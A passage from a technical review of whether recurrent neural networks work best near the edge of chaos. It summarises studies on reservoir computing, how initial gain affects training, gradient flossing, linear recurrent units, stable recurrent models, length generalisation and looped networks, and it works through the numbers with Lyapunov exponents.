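The evidence for the edge of chaos is strongest in tasks that need a long memory. It now comes from physical devices as well as the 25-bit sum. *Design principles for optoelectronic light-scattering reservoir computing at the edge of chaos* (2026) reports that memory capacity in an optical reservoir peaks where the largest Lyapunov exponent is near zero, and cites similar results for reservoirs based on ion gating and on spin waves. Memory capacity measures only memory, so the agreement across these materials isn't evidence about tasks that need little memory.

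For certain families of tasks that need both memory and nonlinearity, *Theory of the Edge-of-Chaos Advantage in Quantum Reservoir Computing* (2026) proves that strongly chaotic quantum reservoirs lose their memory and that reservoirs without interactions can't do the required nonlinear processing. An intermediate setting avoids both problems. The argument plausibly covers NARMA tasks, but it shows only that the optimum lies somewhere between the two extremes.

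Some of the apparent support depends on using the word "edge" loosely. In *Edge of Stability in Nonlinear Photonic Reservoirs* (2026), classification was best at the stability boundary when one parameter was varied. When another was varied, classification was best where the network with input was most stable, although the same network without input was chaotic. The study counts both results as support for a universal principle, but tuning the driven exponent to zero would have missed the second optimum. The review *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026) is more cautious, stating that the benefit of the edge depends on the task, the scale of the input, the architecture, the noise and the readout.

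### Which way each feature moves the optimum

In a network of one linear unit, the best exponent depends on how long the network must remember its input. Let x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t+1), where u is random input with variance 1 and a lies between 0 and 1. The exponent is ln a. An input from D steps ago contributes a^(2D) to the variance of x, and all inputs together contribute 1/(1 − a²). A readout of x can therefore recover a fraction a^(2D)(1 − a²) of that input's variance. This fraction is largest when a² = D/(D + 1), so the best exponent is ½ ln[D/(D + 1)].

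| Steps back | Best exponent | Fraction recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.20 | 0.15 |
| 5 | −0.091 | 0.067 |
| 25 | −0.020 | 0.014 |

**Memory length.** A longer delay moves the optimum closer to zero, but no finite delay makes it exactly zero. Too high a weight hurts performance because older inputs interfere with the one the task needs. This matches the change from the 5-bit to the 25-bit sum, and the poor performance near the edge on Carroll's map task, which needs the input from two steps ago. *Optimizing Memory in Reservoir Computers* (2022) also found that both too little and too much memory increase the error, and that signals need less memory when they quickly lose their correlation with the past.

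The effect of noise depends on where it enters. Noise of constant strength inside the one-unit network lowers the recovered fraction equally at every a, so the best a stays the same. When the noise is in the readout, a larger signal helps, so the best a is higher. If this readout noise has ten times the variance of the input, the best exponent for a delay of 5 rises from −0.091 to about −0.049. In a spiking network, random fluctuations grow with the activity, which moves the optimum away from criticality.

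Averaging over a longer time removes more of the fluctuations, which allows the network to be closer to criticality. Criticality may also help when the readout has access to only a few neurons, but Cramer and colleagues found this only for the parity task. With many units and little noise, a readout can combine weak traces of old inputs, so each trace does not have to be as strong.

A task that combines inputs from different times nonlinearly probably favours stronger recurrence. The evidence is a comparison of parity with sums in a single 32-neuron network, so it is weaker than the evidence for the effect of memory length. If the task only needs a nonlinear function of the current input, the units can compute it without recurrence, and a network far from the edge may do just as well.

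The one-unit formula predicts the direction of these effects but is not a good way to choose an exponent. For the 29-step delay in NARMA-30, it gives an exponent of −0.017, whereas −0.081 was best in Boedecker and colleagues' networks, whose readout used all 150 units. Someone with a new task can still use its memory length to decide which direction to search in.

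## Experiments that train the recurrent weights

A reservoir keeps its random weights, so the gain fixes its dynamics. When gradient descent changes every weight, the gain only sets the starting point, and the network may end up with a very different Lyapunov exponent. Starting near the edge of chaos could still help in three ways. The network may learn its training data faster, or learn data that it otherwise couldn't. It may make fewer errors on new samples of the same kind. It may also keep working on sequences longer than any in the training data. The evidence is good for the first benefit, mixed for the second and limited for the third.

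### Where training starts

In *Transition to chaos separates learning regimes and relates to measure of consciousness*, Mastrovito, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 4,800 networks of 198 tanh units to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each network received an image one row of pixels at a time and had to name the digit after the 28th row. The networks differed in initial gain, which ranged from 0.5 to 5, and in how densely they were connected. The critical gain was the gain at which the largest exponent, measured on real images before training, became positive.

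After 100 passes through the training data, accuracy on new images was highest at the critical gain at every connection density, although denser networks became chaotic at lower gains. Networks that started slightly above the critical gain were still accurate and reached 90 per cent in fewer passes. At gains of about 3 and above, accuracy fell sharply in the denser networks.

The tested gains were mostly 0.25 apart, so the optimum could be on either side of the edge. Stopping every network after 100 passes also favours fast learners, since a network with a low gain may not have finished learning. The accuracy figures therefore mix trainability with generalisation. The task is also short, at 28 steps. Even at an exponent of −0.05, a gradient keeps a quarter of its size over that many steps, so this task doesn't require an initial exponent very close to zero.

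The starting gain also affected how the networks solved the task. At low gains, training changed the input and recurrent weights a lot, and the trained networks' activity was low-dimensional. At higher gains, these weights changed less. A successful network just past the critical gain was therefore more like a reservoir computer, with a readout that relied on largely random recurrent activity. Noise at test time also reduced its accuracy more than that of a low-gain network.

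Networks that started out stable did not always perform well. Mastrovito and colleagues also built networks from the measured connections of 198 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. At high gains these networks began to oscillate strongly, which suppressed the chaos and made the largest exponent negative again. Yet they were less accurate than random networks with equally sparse connections, except at gains below 0.5. This may be partly because training could not change the sign of any of their connections, which rules out many solutions.

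Zhang, Liu and Liu (2024), in *How Initial Connectivity Shapes Biologically Plausible Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that the starting gain, which sets the initial size of the weights, also matters a great deal for learning rules that a brain could plausibly implement, not just for gradient descent.

Networks that have to generate a signal on their own seem to train best when they start slightly on the chaotic side. The FORCE training method keeps the random recurrent weights fixed, feeds the output back into the network, and continually corrects the readout until the output matches a target. According to *Taming the chaos gently*, FORCE works best at a gain just above 1. The paper also introduces a rule that trains some recurrent connections alongside strong fixed ones, and that rule's error was also lowest just above 1. Without input, activity dies out when the gain is below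 1, so the readout has nothing to build a signal from. This explanation doesn't apply to a network that receives input at every step.

In *The dynamics of recurrent neural networks throughout learning*, a conference talk on work with Jason Kim and Dani Bassett, Fakhoury (2023) followed networks as they learned to reproduce a chaotic system. In networks that started near criticality, the positive Lyapunov exponents approached those of the real system faster and more reliably. The set of states these networks visited also converged to the correct shape, which did not happen in networks that started far from criticality. The abstract gives no numbers, so it's hard to tell how near to criticality a network had to start.

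However, a network trained to reproduce a chaotic system should not finish training at the edge of chaos. *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2023) points out that such a network must itself have a positive Lyapunov exponent. Its gradients then inevitably explode over long sequences, so ordinary gradient descent becomes harder as the network gets closer to reproducing the system.

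### What training does to the exponents

Training raised the exponents of Mastrovito and colleagues' stable networks towards zero. They are less consistent about the chaotic networks, reporting in one passage that the exponents of all networks moved closer to zero and in another that those of initially chaotic networks did not decrease. In any case, strongly chaotic networks changed little. The shift in the stable networks is only weak evidence that the edge itself is beneficial, because the task needs information from up to 28 steps ago. Gradient descent therefore has to lengthen the memory of a network that forgets too fast, which brings its exponent closer to zero.

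An exponent of zero can also arise far from any transition to chaos. Engelken and colleagues used FORCE to train a chaotic network to produce a sine wave without input. Its largest exponent was then zero, as happens in any continuous-time network that repeats a cycle without input. If one copy of the network is slightly ahead of another on the cycle, it stays ahead by the same amount. Disturbances in every other direction die out, so the cycle is stable.

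The training method also affects a network's Lyapunov exponents. Engelken and colleagues trained networks of 500 units with an initial gain of 1.5 to respond to a pulse with an oscillation of changing frequency. They compared FORCE, gradient descent and full-FORCE, which adjusts all the recurrent weights until each unit matches its counterpart in a teacher network. Full-FORCE produced the most negative largest exponent, and the rest of its spectrum also fell off faster. A trained network's largest exponent is therefore not necessarily the value the task requires, though the comparison covers only one task. Trained networks also often have several stable states, so a large disturbance may push them from one to another even when the largest exponent is negative.

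### Fixing the exponent during training

Since training changes the dynamics, comparing initial gains can't show what would happen if a network stayed near the edge. Dubinin and Effenberger (2024), in *Fading memory as inductive bias in residual recurrent networks*, designed a network whose exponents barely change as it learns:

x(t+1) = R x(t) + γ tanh(W x(t) + V u(t))

The matrix R is fixed and carries the old state forward. Training changes W and V, but the small factor γ, between 0.001 and 0.1 in practice, limits their effect on the dynamics. The exponents are therefore close to the logarithms of the magnitudes of R's eigenvalues. If R multiplies every unit's state by the same number r, all the exponents are close to ln r.

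One of the tasks was MNIST again, but with one pixel per step, so each image took 784 steps. Over that many steps, R alone multiplies a disturbance by the following factors:

| r | Exponent | Factor after 784 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.010 | 0.0004 |
| 0.999 | −0.001 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.01 | +0.010 | 2,400 |

The same factors apply to the gradients, so r determines how strongly early pixels influence learning. Dubinin and Effenberger found that networks slightly on the stable side of the edge benefited from their long memory, as measured by their best test accuracy and the number of training steps they needed. They also confirmed the trade-off between fast and stable learning that their theory predicts near the edge.

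This is better evidence that the edge matters than a comparison of initial gains, because r continues to control the exponents throughout training. But r also sets how long the network remembers, so this design can't separate the effect of memory length from that of distance from the edge. Other choices of R also helped. Some rotated the state, which suited data with regular rhythms, and others gave different units different memory lengths. R therefore has useful properties besides a single distance from the edge, and for some data they may matter more.

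### Orthogonal weights and gradient flossing

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. A linear network with orthogonal recurrent weights therefore has only zero Lyapunov exponents, and its gradients neither vanish nor explode. *RotRNN* (2024) uses rotations to build a model for long sequences. In a tanh network, though, an orthogonal matrix preserves gradients only while the units stay near zero. If every unit has a slope of 0.9 at each step, a gradient shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size over 100 steps.

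*Gradient Flossing* controls the exponents of the actual network, including the effect of the tanh. It runs the usual QR procedure on a stretch of input to calculate the k largest exponents, and then uses gradient descent to reduce

λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_k²

This pushes all k exponents towards zero, whether they start positive or negative. Controlling only the largest exponent would not be enough, because a learning signal usually has several components. After T steps, the ratio between the strongest and the weakest of m directions is about exp((λ₁ − λ_m)T). If λ₁ and λ_m differ by 0.1, the signal in the strongest direction is about 22,000 times as strong as in the weakest after 100 steps, and the weakest has almost no effect on gradient descent.

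The experiments used networks of 80 tanh units with an initial gain of 1, which is supposedly ideal. One task was to reproduce the input from d steps earlier. Ordinary networks learned this reliably only up to a delay of about 20, and flossing before training extended the limit to 40. A harder task was to report whether the bits from d/2 and d steps earlier differed. Ordinary networks did no better than chance at delays of 40 or more. Flossing before training helped, but performance fell to chance at a delay of 70. Networks flossed again after 500 rounds of training reached more than 80 per cent accuracy at that delay.

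Longer delays required more exponents near zero. This may be partly because the network must hold every bit it has yet to use, so a longer delay also means more bits to store. Penalising only the spectral radius, or the Jacobians of single steps, did not produce the same improvement. This strongly supports using the Lyapunov spectrum over simpler measures, because the improvement depends on how successive Jacobians combine. Flossing also improved networks that started with orthogonal weights.

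These results mainly measure trainability. The inputs were endless random streams, so a network that learned the rule would also handle new samples. Flossing throughout training could reduce performance, so pushing the Lyapunov exponents closer to zero was not always better. *Gradient Flossing* suggests a trade-off between carrying gradients over long times and the nonlinear processing that a task needs. A network that preserves every small difference can't also merge inputs that should lead to the same answer.

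### Eigenvalues inside the unit circle by construction

Another way to keep a network near the boundary is to make its recurrence linear and put the nonlinear processing between layers. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (2023) did this with the linear recurrent unit, in which each component of the state follows

x_j(t+1) = exp(−ν_j + iθ_j) x_j(t) + (input to component j)

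Here i is the imaginary unit, θ_j makes the component rotate, which lets it represent rhythms, and ν_j sets how fast it decays. The eigenvalue's magnitude is exp(−ν_j), which is below 1 when ν_j is positive. *Rotation-free Online Handwritten Character Recognition Using Linear Recurrent Units* (2026) relies on this constraint to keep the state from exploding over long sequences.

The Lyapunov exponents of this recurrence are −ν_j, whatever the input. In the recurrence's own coordinates, the spectral radius equals the largest singular value. Stability measures that can conflict in a tanh network therefore give the same answer here, and the designer can set the distance from the edge directly. A similar result holds for state-space models, whose recurrence comes from a differential equation. If a component x changes at the rate a·x plus its input, a time step of length Δ multiplies its old value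 by exp(aΔ), which has a magnitude below 1 if the real part of a is negative.

The linear recurrent unit starts with its eigenvalues on a ring near the unit circle. A component whose eigenvalue has magnitude 0.9 halves in under 7 steps, while one at 0.999 takes 693. Guaranteeing stability improved test accuracy on most tasks in the Long Range Arena, a benchmark of sequences with thousands of steps, and it helped more clearly when the ring was closer to the circle. The edge-of-chaos rule of thumb may therefore work best in networks that can't become chaotic.

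Training remains delicate close to the circle, even when gradients don't explode. Vanishing and exploding gradients "are not the end of the story", as the subtitle of *Recurrent neural networks* (2024) puts it. A network of one unit illustrates the problem. If x(t+1) = a x(t) + u with constant u, x settles at u/(1 − a). Raising a from 0.5 to 0.505 changes this value by 1 per cent, but the same increase from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles it. A learning rate that suits the first unit could be far too high for the second. Training the logarithm of ν, rather than a itself, largely removes the problem, because a given step then changes the settled value by about the same percentage everywhere near the circle.

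### Networks that must stay stable

Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, asked whether networks need to be near instability. Their stable models shrink the difference between any two states by at least a fixed factor at every step. For a tanh network, this is Jaeger's condition that the largest singular value be below 1. They found that imposing stability often did not reduce performance on a variety of sequence tasks.

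Miller and Hardt also proved that a feedforward network, which receives only a limited number of recent inputs, can closely approximate a stable recurrent network, including during training. If a difference between two states is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, less than 1 per cent of it remains after 44 steps, so a network that receives only the last 44 inputs can compute nearly the same state. With a factor of 0.99, it would need 459 inputs. Miller and Hardt use this result to explain why feedforward networks had replaced recurrent ones in translation and speech synthesis. It also follows that if no feedforward network can approximate the solution to a task, any recurrent network that solves it must be unstable in their sense.

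This result is evidence against the claim that good networks must reach the edge of chaos, but not against the claim that they should stay just below it. An orthogonal matrix multiplied by 0.99 satisfies the stability condition, and its Lyapunov exponent at rest is only −0.01. Large random matrices satisfy the condition only at gains below about 0.5, where the exponent is below −0.69. Training can give a stable network a long memory, which random weights rarely do. Keeping the spectral radius near 1 may therefore matter less when training can determine which directions of the network's state retain information.

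### What generalisation bounds add

A generalisation bound is a guarantee that, with high probability, the error on new data exceeds the training error by no more than a certain amount. Such bounds often favour stable networks, because in an unstable one a small change to the weights can change the output a lot, so the training data have to rule out many more behaviours.

Suppose that two tanh networks with N units start in the same state and receive the same input, but their recurrent matrices differ by a matrix whose largest singular value is ε. If s is the largest singular value of the first network's matrix, the distance between their states after T steps is at most

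ε√N (1 + s + s² + … + s^(T−1))

Each step multiplies the existing distance by at most s and adds at most ε√N. After 100 steps, the sum in brackets is about 10 for s = 0.9, exactly 100 for s = 1 and about 138,000 for s = 1.1. When s is below 1, the sum stays under a limit that doesn't depend on the sequence length. When s is 1, it grows in proportion to the length, and when s is above 1, it grows exponentially.

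To turn this into a bound, one can replace the continuous range of weights with a grid fine enough that every network behaves almost like some network on the grid. With M networks on the grid and n training examples, training and test error differ by at most roughly √(ln M / 2n). A larger s requires a finer grid, which increases M.

The bound on the gap is far too loose to be useful in practice. The fully connected networks in Mastrovito and colleagues' experiment had 39,006 recurrent weights, and MNIST has 60,000 training images. With these numbers, the bound exceeds 1 once each weight can take 22 different values. An error rate can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound then guarantees nothing, even for a strongly contracting network. For s = 2 and 28 steps, the grid would have to be about 28 million times finer than for s = 0.9.

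The bound is also a poor guide to the edge of chaos. For a large random network with a gain of 1, s is about 2, so the bound allows disturbances to double at every step, even though they shrink when the network receives input. More refined arguments can count something other than individual weights, but if they still multiply the worst-case stretch at each step, the threshold remains a singular value of 1. This is the boundary of Miller and Hardt's stable models, not the edge of chaos, where the exponent is zero.

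### Sequences longer than those in training

A network can perform perfectly on new sequences of the same length as its training examples and still fail on longer ones. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* with Transformers, which process all the items of a sequence in parallel and can use information from the other items when processing each one. Five people each held a ball of a different colour, and the model had to state who held which ball after a series of swaps between pairs. The training examples had 2 to 10 swaps.

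An ordinary Transformer passes its input through a fixed number of different layers. The recurrent version, a looped network, applies the same block once for every swap in the problem. Both got every answer right on new problems with 2 to 10 swaps. The table shows the percentage of longer problems on which each network got all five balls right.

| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
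| Recurrent, one layer | 90.6 | 4.6 |
| The same, with absolute positions | 18.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, with absolute positions and swaps spelled out in words | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fixed depth, seven layers | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| Recurrent, four wider layers | 99.4 | 35.1 |
| Fixed depth, twelve wider layers | 38.1 | 0.0 |

Recurrence clearly helped but was not sufficient. Giving the same recurrent model the absolute position of every item, as is common in Transformers, reduced its accuracy from 90.6 to 18.0 per cent. The model does not encounter the later positions during training, so it is not trained to treat swaps there like any others. All the recurrent models had near-zero accuracy on 40 to 80 swaps.

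If every swap carried the same risk of error, 90.6 per cent accuracy at about 15 swaps would imply about 82 per cent at 30. The small recurrent model scored only 4.6 per cent on problems with 20 to 40 swaps, so the risk per swap must be higher on longer problems. Small errors in the internal state could grow until they change the answer, which a positive exponent would explain. But longer problems could also take the model into states that training didn't prepare it for, and this can happen in a stable network. Jung and colleagues explain their results by whether the model can reuse what it has learned at other lengths, and they do not invoke the edge of chaos. Moderately increasing the number of iterations at test time improved accuracy on longer problems, so the state doesn't simply deteriorate as the loop continues.

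A different recurrent design kept working for much longer. In *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*, Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026) trained models to read a stream of brackets and predict which bracket would close the most recent open one. Their model updates its state several times for each new symbol and never resets it. After training on streams of up to 40 symbols, it still predicted about 80 per cent of symbols correctly in streams of 100,000.

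Comparisons between versions of the model suggested that it helps to let the current state partly determine how its parts combine, as in attention or gating, and to mix the state's features nonlinearly. Ordinary LSTMs and a state-space model did worse on longer streams, so a recurrence that is stable by design doesn't guarantee length generalisation.

Brackets in this task nest at most five deep, so the model never has to remember more than five open brackets, however long the stream. Takashiro and colleagues found that the model's internal states formed groups according to features such as the current depth, and that it reused these groups throughout the stream. A network at the edge of chaos has a disadvantage for this kind of memory. If a linear unit with weight 1 stores a value and receives random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 at every step, its error after 100,000 steps has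 a standard deviation of about 0.32. The tanh unit with weight 1.5, whose exponent of −0.93 is far from the edge, can hold one bit under the same noise with an error of about 0.0011, however long the sequence, because it pulls the state back after every disturbance.

Nearness to the edge can also make a network more likely to reach states that did not occur in training. Suppose a linear unit with weight 0.999 starts at zero and receives random input with variance 1. Its state has a standard deviation of 9.5 after 100 steps, but this rises to 22.4 on much longer sequences. A readout trained on only 100 steps would therefore encounter many states on longer sequences that were missing from its training data. With a weight of 0.9, the standard deviation reaches its final value of 2.3 well before step 100. The slow components that help a network learn long dependencies are thus the most likely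 to leave their training range on longer sequences.

These calculations concern single units, but a trained network can combine a few slow components with many that correct errors. One could run a direct test with Dubinin and Effenberger's design by training networks with different values of r on short sequences, selecting those that do equally well on new short sequences, and comparing them on long ones.

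## Lyapunov exponents as predictors across many trained networks

To choose among trained networks, it is enough to have a measurement that identifies the better performers, even if it doesn't explain why they perform better. Several groups have looked for one by training dozens to thousands of networks and comparing their Lyapunov exponents with their performance. The largest exponent, whose sign defines the edge of chaos, was an unreliable predictor. It did nearly as well as the best summary of the whole spectrum on one task, but no better than chance on another.

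### Different tasks, different exponents

In 2020, Vogt and colleagues trained 60 LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* from the previous 100. They varied the learning rate and the dropout rate (the share of units randomly switched off during training). Networks whose largest exponent was closer to zero after training had a lower loss on held-out text. The overall shape of the spectrum was less informative.

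Vogt and colleagues also trained 30 LSTMs to predict human movement from motion-capture recordings, varying the range of the initial weights. Networks with a less negative mean across all their exponents had lower loss. They had expected the relevant statistic to differ between this task and text prediction. Text arrives one character at a time, so a single slow direction may be enough to carry what the network needs, whereas movement data require it to track many quantities at once. For a new task, one would have to guess in advance which statistic predicts the loss.

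The correlation between loss and the largest exponent in the text experiment may also have a common cause. If the learning rate is too low, the network remains poorly trained, which raises its loss and could also leave its largest exponent far below zero.

### Four thousand networks on three tasks

Vogt, Zheng and Shlizerman (2022), in *Lyapunov-Guided Representation of Recurrent Neural Network Performance*, made the same comparison on a much larger scale:

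- **Signal reconstruction.** They used FORCE to train 1,200 random networks to produce a sum of four sine waves. The networks differed in their gain and in their random weights.
- **Character prediction.** They trained 1,200 LSTMs on *War and Peace*, with 64 to 512 units and various ranges of initial weights.
- **Digit recognition.** They trained 1,600 networks to read MNIST images one row at a time, with 200 networks of each of eight designs. These included the standard tanh network, the LSTM, the GRU and several designs that constrain the dynamics to preserve information.

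They counted a network as accurate if its final loss was below a cutoff. For characters and digits this was the median loss, so half of the networks were accurate by definition. They then split the networks at the median of some statistic, such as the largest exponent, and labelled one half accurate. The F1 score measures how good these labels are. It combines precision P, the share of networks with the label that really are accurate, and recall R, the share of accurate networks that have the label:

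F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Suppose 50 of 100 networks are accurate and 50 have the label. If 43 networks are in both groups, precision and recall are both 43/50, so F1 is 0.86. Random labels would put about 25 networks in both groups, giving an F1 of about 0.5. Chance is also about 0.5 for signal reconstruction if its cutoff, a loss of 0.57, splits the networks roughly in half.

| Statistic | Signal reconstruction | Characters | Digits |
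|---|---|---|---|
| Largest exponent | 0.504 | 0.859 | 0.566 |
| Mean exponent | 0.705 | 0.834 | 0.609 |
| Main direction of variation in the spectrum | 0.703 | 0.860 | 0.608 |
| Learned summary of the spectrum | 0.724 | 0.877 | 0.859 |

The largest Lyapunov exponent was a good predictor for character prediction, as it had been in 2020. It was useless for signal reconstruction and only slightly better than chance for digits.

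These low scores are compatible with the edge-of-chaos rule, because a single cutoff can't separate a middle range from the values on both sides of it. Suppose the exponents are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, and the accurate half of the networks lies within 0.05 of zero. Distance from zero would then identify every accurate network, but a split at the median would score only 0.5. Something similar may have happened on signal reconstruction, where a network that has learned to repeat a cycle can have a largest exponent of about zero, while failed networks may lie on either side. Splitting the networks by their distance from zero would have tested the rule more directly.

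The learned summary comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Vogt and colleagues trained it both to reconstruct the spectrum and to predict the corresponding network's loss. The summary therefore had information about the losses that the simple splits lacked. To check whether this explained its advantage on the digit task, they also fitted a linear regression to the raw spectra. The regression scored 0.62, against 0.88 for the learned summary, so a weighted sum of the exponents would not have been enough.

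The learned summary may have succeeded on digits partly because it reflected each network's design. Networks of the same design often had similar summaries, and no standard tanh network was accurate. Design can't explain all of the success, because the summary also separated accurate from inaccurate networks within the other designs. A classifier given only the name of the design would still be a useful comparison.

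Some individual spectra also contradict the idea that exponents near zero are enough. The coupled oscillatory and antisymmetric networks had almost the same spectrum, with most exponents close to zero, but the oscillatory network's loss was about ten times as high. The GRU was among the best networks, although about half its exponents were well below zero.

### Predicting the result before training ends

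An exponent would be most useful if it could identify promising networks before they are fully trained. Vogt and colleagues tested this on the digit task by measuring spectra before training and at several points during it, then predicting which networks would be accurate at the end. For each statistic, they chose the cutoff that gave the best F1 score on separate validation data.

With a cutoff chosen this way, the right baseline is an F1 score of 0.67 rather than 0.5, because labelling every network accurate gives a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 50 per cent. The mean exponent scored 0.71 before training by doing nearly the same, with a recall of 99 per cent and a precision of 56 per cent. The largest exponent scored between 0.72 and 0.76, and the learned summary between 0.85 and 0.90. Precision and recall are more informative here than F1, so the table gives both in per cent,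 with precision first.

| Share of training completed | Largest exponent | Learned summary | Loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 / 65 | 77 / 94 | – |
| 10% | 93 / 61 | 87 / 92 | 95 / 17 |
| 20% | 94 / 60 | 87 / 92 | 98 / 46 |
| 50% | 94 / 59 | 84 / 89 | 97 / 78 |

The learned summary is better for finding nearly all the accurate networks. But precision matters more to someone who needs just one good network, and the largest exponent was more precise. Of the networks it selected before training, 90 per cent turned out to be accurate, compared with about half of all networks. This may again be partly because it excluded designs that do badly on the task.

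The loss after a tenth of the training had an even higher precision, and recording it takes no extra work. Its recall was low, probably because of the cutoff. Vogt and colleagues seem to have used the cutoff for the final loss throughout, and few networks get below it so early. Ranking networks by their early loss might have found many more of the accurate ones.

The learned summary also has to be trained on finished networks. The main digit experiment used 70 per cent of its 1,600 networks to train the autoencoder. Anyone who has trained that many networks probably already has a good one, so the method is useful only if they will train many more for the same task.

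### Looped networks on harder problems

All these tests used new samples of the same kind as the training data. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, tested looped networks on harder problems. These networks receive the same problem at every iteration. Harder problems may need more iterations, so it matters whether the extra iterations improve the answer, leave it unchanged or ruin it.

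They trained the networks with 16 iterations, on 800 examples for each level of difficulty, and tested them with up to 128. The harder problems were no larger than the easy ones but needed more steps of reasoning:

- **Sudoku.** Up to half of the cells were blank in training, and up to 70 per cent in the tests. Any valid solution counted as correct, because boards with many blanks often have several.
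- **Reachability.** The network had to find every point in a 16-point graph that is connected to a given starting point. The farthest of these was 2 or 3 links away in training and up to 12 in the tests.
- **Addition.** The network added two 32-bit numbers. The longest run of consecutive carries was 2 or 4 in training and up to 28 in the tests.

Viakhirev and colleagues sorted the trained networks by their largest exponent. They called a network settling if the exponent was below −0.05, marginal if it was between −0.05 and 0.05, and drifting if it was above 0.05. Even exponents this close to zero have a large effect over many iterations. Between iterations 16 and 128, a small disturbance shrinks to 0.4 per cent of its size at an exponent of −0.05 and grows to 270 times its size at +0.05.

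In a looped network, the exponent also describes how quickly the state settles. Because the input never changes, the states at iterations t and t + 1 are like two copies of the network that receive the same input from different starting states. If they are close together, the difference between them grows or shrinks at the rate given by the exponent, so with a negative exponent the state moves less at each iteration. This reasoning doesn't apply to a network that receives new input at every step, since the input keeps its state moving.

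### When extra iterations can't change the answer

Viakhirev and colleagues proved a condition under which further iterations are safe. Let z_t be the state at iteration t, and δ_t the distance from z_t to z_{t+1}. The total distance still to be travelled is

R_t = δ_t + δ_{t+1} + δ_{t+2} + …

Let the margin μ be the distance from z_t within which every state gives the same answer. If R_t is smaller than μ, the answer can no longer change, because no later state can be farther from z_t than the length of the path to it.

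For example, suppose the state moves by 0.02 at the current iteration and by 5 per cent less at each later one. The remaining path is then 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 long, so a margin of 0.5 guarantees that the answer won't change. If the state instead keeps moving by 0.02 per iteration, it could cross the same margin after 25 iterations, and the answer would look stable until then. Movements that shrink too slowly don't give a guarantee either, since a sum such as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit.

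The proof doesn't show that the answer is correct. It also requires the movement to keep shrinking forever, which a measurement over a limited number of iterations can't establish.

The experiments agree with the proof. In one set of 304 runs, 164 networks learned their training problems well enough to count as competent. Of these, 17 were settling, 129 marginal and 18 drifting. When run for 128 iterations, no settling network lost more than 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, while 30 per cent of the marginal and 22 per cent of the drifting networks lost more than 10 points. A clearly negative exponent was therefore a good sign that extra iterations are safe, but an exponent near or above zero was only a weak sign of danger, because most of those networks lost no more than 10 points.

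### Which measurement predicts success on harder problems

Keeping an answer stable is easier than solving a harder problem. To compare predictors of success on harder problems, Viakhirev and colleagues used the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. One can read it as a probability. Pick one run at random from those that succeeded on harder problems and one from those that did not. The AUC is the probability that the successful run has the higher value of the predictor. A useless predictor scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Over the 304 runs, the values were as follows:

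| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Size of the largest exponent, ignoring its sign | 0.390 |
| Spread of the spectrum | 0.846 |
| Accuracy on the training problems | 0.851 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that lower values go with success. Successful networks tended to have a largest exponent closer to zero, as the edge-of-chaos rule predicts, but the AUC for closeness to zero as a predictor of success is only 0.61. This means that in about four out of ten pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful network, the unsuccessful network was closer to zero.

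The spread is the difference between the largest and eighth-largest exponents. In the networks that did best on harder Sudoku boards, it was 0.41, so disturbances died out much faster in some directions than in others. In most failed networks, the eight exponents were almost equal. Viakhirev and colleagues suggest that an algorithm needs different directions of the state for different functions. But the useful spread depends on the task. Networks succeeded on reachability with a spread of 0.07 to 0.14, a range that would have suggested failure on Sudoku.

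*Gradient Flossing* improved learning by doing nearly the opposite, pushing many exponents to the same value, zero. The tasks may explain the difference, because those networks had to store inputs that they would not receive again, whereas a looped network receives the whole problem at every iteration and much of its state can decay.

Training accuracy predicted success as well as the spread did, and it doesn't require calculating exponents. Their AUC values don't show whether the spread improves the prediction once training accuracy is known. There is some evidence that it does, because among settling networks alone the spread separated successful from unsuccessful runs with an AUC of 0.872.

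### Changing the exponent with one training term

Viakhirev and colleagues went beyond correlation by changing how they trained the networks. The training of their own design, CoRE, includes a term that penalises how far the state moves at the last iteration, so the network learns to make its answer a fixed point, a state that further iterations leave unchanged.

Removing this term raised the largest exponent on Sudoku from −0.06 to +0.10, and accuracy on the easiest unseen difficulty level fell from 34 to 3 per cent. The exponent could have predicted this drop, unlike training accuracy, which was perfect for both versions. On reachability, the version without the term still reached 97 per cent accuracy, but lost up to 37 points when it ran for longer.

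Adding the term also helped a generic looped network, raising the share of harder addition problems it solved from 12 to 88 per cent. Without the term, extra iterations ruined even answers the network had got right, and adding it prevented this loss. As the weight of the term increased in small steps, the damage from extra iterations disappeared as soon as the exponent became clearly negative, but accuracy on harder problems required a higher weight. A control version that penalised changes in the answer instead of the state solved none of the harder Sudoku boards. On reachability, it was accurate at first but lost nearly all its accuracy with more iterations.

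The term had less consistent effects in other designs. In UT/URM and FPRM, it made the largest exponent negative in all 40 runs on addition and reachability, and it greatly reduced the damage from extra iterations on addition. Despite the same change in sign, accuracy on harder addition problems rose from 28 to 49 per cent in FPRM but fell from 72 to 54 per cent in UT/URM. EqR has a similar penalty built in, and removing it raised accuracy from 12 to 100 per cent on addition and from 1 to 34 per cent on Sudoku.

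These experiments show that the training term affects both the exponent and performance, but they don't establish that it improves performance by changing the exponent, and Viakhirev and colleagues don't claim that it does. The evidence for this link is stronger for safety, where the proof supplies a mechanism and the effect was similar across designs, than for accuracy on harder problems.

### Settled on the wrong answer

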